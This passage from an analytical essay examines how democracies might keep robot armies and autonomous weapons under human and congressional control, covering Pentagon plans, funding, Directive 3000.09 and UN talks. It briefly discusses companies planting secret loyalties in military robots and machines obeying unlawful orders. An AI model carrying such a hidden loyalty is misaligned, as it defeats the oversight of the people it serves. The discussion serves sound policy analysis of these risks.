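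The Pentagon plans to put its drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but an internal memo of 30 November says that if legislation isn't forthcoming, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). There are good military reasons for a single headquarters, and it would not by itself give one person an obedient army. But the memo shows that an executive may think it has little need of Congress when reorganising its machines.

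Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before his public break with the Pentagon, argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. Amodei rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people. He treats fully autonomous weapons differently because a democracy may need them to defend itself, but he fears that too few people would control them. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive, and new civil-liberties laws or perhaps even a constitutional amendment. An amendment would be the hardest of these limits to remove, but also the hardest to pass, since both require the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

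A minimum number of operators would address his fear directly. If one person could control no more than 20 armed robots, a force of 1.3 million would need 65,000 operators on duty at all times, or about 270,000 people working 40-hour weeks, which is enough for refusal to spread. But operators need radio links, which an enemy can jam, so the pressure to drop the rule would be greatest in a war. A government could also easily keep the operators but take away their power by letting the machines act unless someone objected in time.

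Congress's control of money is the oldest safeguard. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, because the founders feared a permanent army under the president's control. Presidents have found ways around Congress. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to spend military construction money on a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the votes to override him. During the shutdown of October 2025, the administration paid the troops with about $8 billion of unspent research money. Robots, unlike soldiers, don't need monthly pay, so a government with a robot army would depend less on Congress for money, and one that also owned the robot factories would depend on it even less.

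Forethought would share AI that is good at strategy with nearly everyone, give hacking abilities first to those defending important systems, and keep weapons design restricted and overseen by several public bodies. This division is sensible, but the export controls on Anthropic's models showed how quickly officials can cut off public access.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) argues that passing laws won't be enough, because an executive with superintelligence would be too strong for today's courts and legislators to oversee. He wants courts and legislators to have their own AI, with people still in charge, and thinks the whole system should be robust enough to survive the election of a would-be tyrant. Rose Hadshar of Forethought makes a similar case in an interview with Qureshi, and would give AI to investigative journalists too. AI could read every order a robot force received, which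 would be too many for congressional staff. But it can't read orders that the Pentagon withholds, so the law would also have to require the machines to send their logs to Congress or a court automatically.

Hadshar is less enthusiastic about audits for secret loyalties, which she thinks help only with some kinds of power grab and could shift the danger from one group to another. For example, audits that stopped a company from planting a loyalty in the army's robots would leave the president with a force he could trust completely. In the cost formula, the ruler's doubts about his machines helped hold him back.

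Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that they would still prevent many coups. It reasons that some leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy, and that removing a protection alerts everyone who relied on it. It also argues that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own. The Anthropic dispute weakens that argument, since the government replaced the supplier. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

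### The rules in late 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the deputy secretary approved in January of that year. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

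Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Small Wars Journal reports that the memorandum also ordered a yearly review to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A machine could respect the chain of command and still break the law, by obeying an unlawful order from the right person. According to Mondaq, the memorandum also requires the AI to operate under law and policy, and makes commanders accountable for avoiding censorship and unauthorised surveillance. A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rushed update could shorten testing or limit operators' judgement. The department can rewrite any new version without a vote in Congress.

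CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon. In April 2026 the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

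Congress has mostly asked to be notified of decisions about autonomous weapons. The annual defence act for 2026 requires notifying it of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A president can't repeal the notification requirement alone, but it doesn't let Congress block a waiver. A Senate panel has since approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Rules in a statute would be much stronger than a directive, because changing them takes another statute.

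### Treaties, allies and rivals

Talks at the United Nations in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm commitment to rein them in*. The expert group doing this work can still recommend a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the 128 parties to the convention that hosted the talks decide by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push to agree on binding rules quickly, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

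Supporters could write a treaty without the countries that oppose one, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that had joined, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave because they feared Russia. They had to give six months' notice. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover robot police, since the Geneva convention excludes riots and other internal disturbances unless a new protocol says otherwise.

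An allied agreement might go further. Forethought and Aschenbrenner both point to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, before Hiroshima. But the agreement was secret, and in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear information. In 1948 Britain gave up its veto in return for limited cooperation. By then it had little to bargain with, because the bombs, the factories and most of the scientists were in the United States.

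Allies would have more influence over an AI project if it depended on something they could withhold, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips. Forethought suggests keeping parts of the supply chain in several countries for this reason. Hadshar prefers an international body that buys from several competing AI developers to one that puts all development in a single project. Such a body would resemble Intelsat, the organisation that began running international communications satellites in the 1960s. Either arrangement would give other governments a say that a president could not cancel without consequences, at least until American factories could make everything the project needed.

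Rival powers might also insist on human control, because each fears an accidental attack by the other's machines. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Extending this to robot armies would be much harder. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring its neutrons, but nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do. An inspector could count the operators in a control room without learning whether the robots needed them. A foreign rival also wants protection for itself, and has little reason to care whether the other country's soldiers or machines would refuse to fire on their own people.
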